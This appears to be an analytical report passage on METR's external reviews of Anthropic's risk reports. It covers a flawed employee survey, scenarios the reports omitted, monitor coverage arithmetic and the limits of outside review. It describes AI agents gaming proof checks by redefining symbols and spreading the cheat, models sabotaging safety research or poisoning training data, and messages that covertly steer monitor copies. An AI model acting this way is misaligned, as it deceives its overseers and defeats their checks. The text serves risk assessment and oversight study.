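The three pathways in the structural row are subtle sabotage of safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, and sabotage of government decisions. For each, Anthropic relied partly on its alignment assessment, tests and investigations meant to reveal whether the model has harmful goals. If that assessment missed something, all three estimates would be too low at once, as with the two generators that share a fuel tank. METR noticed this dependence and thought the assessment was not sensitive enough to justify relying on it so heavily.

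### The survey of sixteen employees

Most of the objections to the R&D report concern one survey. Most of Anthropic's tests in this area had become too easy for its models, so the company relied mainly on the judgement of 16 employees. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Three thought this was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

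The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which covered any chance below 50%. If every employee had put the chance at 40%, all 16 would have chosen "unlikely". Anthropic also followed up only with the five people whose answers implied a higher risk, so anyone who misread the question and gave too reassuring an answer would not have been corrected. The reviewers had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five, though they saw only summaries of the conversations.

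One of those five had never directly answered the question. In its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR had accepted that all five changed their answers. It found the error a few weeks later, while reviewing the R&D report, mainly because Anthropic had given it more detail about the same survey.

METR expected Anthropic to make small corrections, clarifying what had happened to the missing answer and restoring the word "modest" to its description of the question. The four other significant issues, including the one about a missing scenario, remained in the updated review. METR (2026) said it "would likely disagree" with Anthropic's conclusion based on the original report's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests and months of public use also supported the conclusion.

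### Missing scenarios

Counting minor issues as well, the three reviews contain 44 issues. On a fairly generous count, five concern a scenario or a cause that Anthropic had left out of its argument:

- AI could greatly speed up AI research while people still chose its direction.
- Harmful goals could arise in stages of training other than reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.
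- AI could hold back safety work by steering a team towards the wrong questions, as well as by sabotaging its experiments.
- Harmful behaviour could spread among copies of the model outside the company and then reach the copies inside it.
- A message that looks harmless to people could change how other copies of the model behave, including those that monitor the rest.

METR considered only the first two significant. Four of the five seem to be the reviewers' own findings, though each extends a danger Anthropic had already described.

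The exception is the acceleration of AI research, which Anthropic had named long before the review. Its policy on catastrophic risks has included a threshold for dramatic acceleration since March 2025, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The February 2026 version described AI compressing two years of progress into one. The current definition, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives the example that if better algorithms and more computing power together normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the rate of progress would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

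The R&D report mentioned that Anthropic was monitoring the pace of progress for signs of acceleration, but its main argument was that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR pointed out that progress might still become dangerously fast if people chose what to study and AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis. An auditor could have found this gap by comparing the argument with Anthropic's policy.

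None of the reviews added a new sabotage pathway. The pilot report listed nine and the Opus 4.6 report eight, and METR agreed both times that low risk across the listed pathways meant low sabotage risk overall. The later list has no separate entry for leaks that sabotage the developer. Anthropic may have had a good reason for dropping it, but neither review discusses the change. The reviewers' agreement is therefore limited evidence that the list was complete.

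### Cheating that spreads between agents

Later in 2026, accounts of cheating spreading between AI agents made it possible to check one of the scenarios in the reviewed reports. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One discovered it could redefine the symbols in a problem to make an unproven statement trivially true. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

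Such incidents don't establish how much the agents influence one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which agents shared exploits on a message board. Those agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to influence. This explanation fits the mathematics case less well, because the agents there were looking for good techniques.

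Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, covered the spread of misalignment between agents. In passages that METR quotes, Anthropic considered whether the model could pass misaligned objectives to other sessions by editing code, sending messages or getting people to post its text. It thought some human operator would probably notice if unusual information reached hundreds of copies of the model. It also considered misalignment that spreads by itself, and judged that its likelihood and effectiveness "both appear very limited".

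The reviewers raised four minor issues about these passages. They doubted that people would notice every harmful message, and objected that Anthropic had "assumed away" spread outside the company. They also thought Anthropic had not explained why self-spreading misalignment was so unlikely, or made clear whether its argument depended on catching a large spread or on the spread being harmless. After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped every issue except the one about harmful messages that look harmless.

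An auditor who checked only whether the report mentioned spread would have passed it. The mathematics case casts doubt on the reassurance that came with the scenario. Anthropic's argument was mostly about strange information that would attract attention, but an accepted cheat can look like ordinary, successful work.

Suppose that a bad habit spreads to 100 sessions and an automatic monitor examines a random tenth of all sessions, about the coverage that METR reported for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If the monitor recognises the habit whenever it sees it, the chance of missing every case is

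0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 38,000

If it recognises only one in a hundred of the cases it examines, the chance of missing them all is

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

In the first calculation, Anthropic's confidence looks justified even with limited coverage. In the second, having more people read the monitor's alerts would hardly help, because the monitor would usually produce none.

Spread also matters when one agent checks another's work. Suppose each agent cheats 2% of the time. If they cheat independently, both cheat in 0.04% of cases. If the checker's rate rises to 40% when the first agent cheats, both cheat in 0.8% of cases, or 20 times as often. These figures are invented, but they show why a model that treats agents as independent could have a serious structural error.

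Cheating on a task is much less serious than sabotage that leads to a catastrophe, and agents that copy shortcuts may not copy more harmful behaviour. These cases therefore do not show that Anthropic's overall conclusion was wrong, but they give reviewers a good reason to ask for evidence before accepting that spread between agents is unlikely.

### What the reviews are for

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for obligations that might later apply under the company's policy. They published it with an internal review and one by METR. The current policy goes further and aims for "credible, independent external parties" to review risk reports. OpenAI said its gpt-oss review was meant to confirm its methods. None of these aims includes certifying that a list of dangers is complete, although readers may take the reviews that way.

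The developers also agreed to the terms on which METR worked. Anthropic saw both 2026 reviews before publication and had the right to veto them, but did not. METR made only one change, rewording a minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained its models. Anthropic also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, which would have made a veto harder to hide. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive information.

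METR has since tried an arrangement closer to an independent reanalysis. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it made its own assessment of the risks from internal AI use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the publication, but METR warns that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

Developers can decline outside scrutiny. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not submit its latest model for testing by a leading British safety institute in September. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), notes that the Trust had not requested one for the report published in August.

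That report disclosed a serious gap in the filters Anthropic uses to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rated the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access. The gap existed when Anthropic published its February report, but METR had reviewed only that report's R&D section. A reviewer of the sections on biological weapons might have found the gap by asking which users the filters did not cover. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has also assessed a recent Anthropic risk report, but there are still few outside reviews.

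Nobody can calculate a detection rate from these reviews, because the total number of faults in the reports is unknown. A capture-recapture estimate of that total would need two independent lists of faults. The internal and outside reviews of the pilot report were not independent, because Anthropic gave METR a draft of the internal review soon after the outside review began.

The kind of AI catastrophe these reports describe has also never happened, so reviewers face the same problem as analysts of a reactor that has run safely for ten years. METR gave some weight to the absence of major incidents while Opus 4.6 was in public use. This is good evidence that the model could not automate a whole field of research, since some of its many users would probably have noticed. It is much weaker evidence about sabotage, which might be rare or hard to see and could take years to contribute to a disaster.
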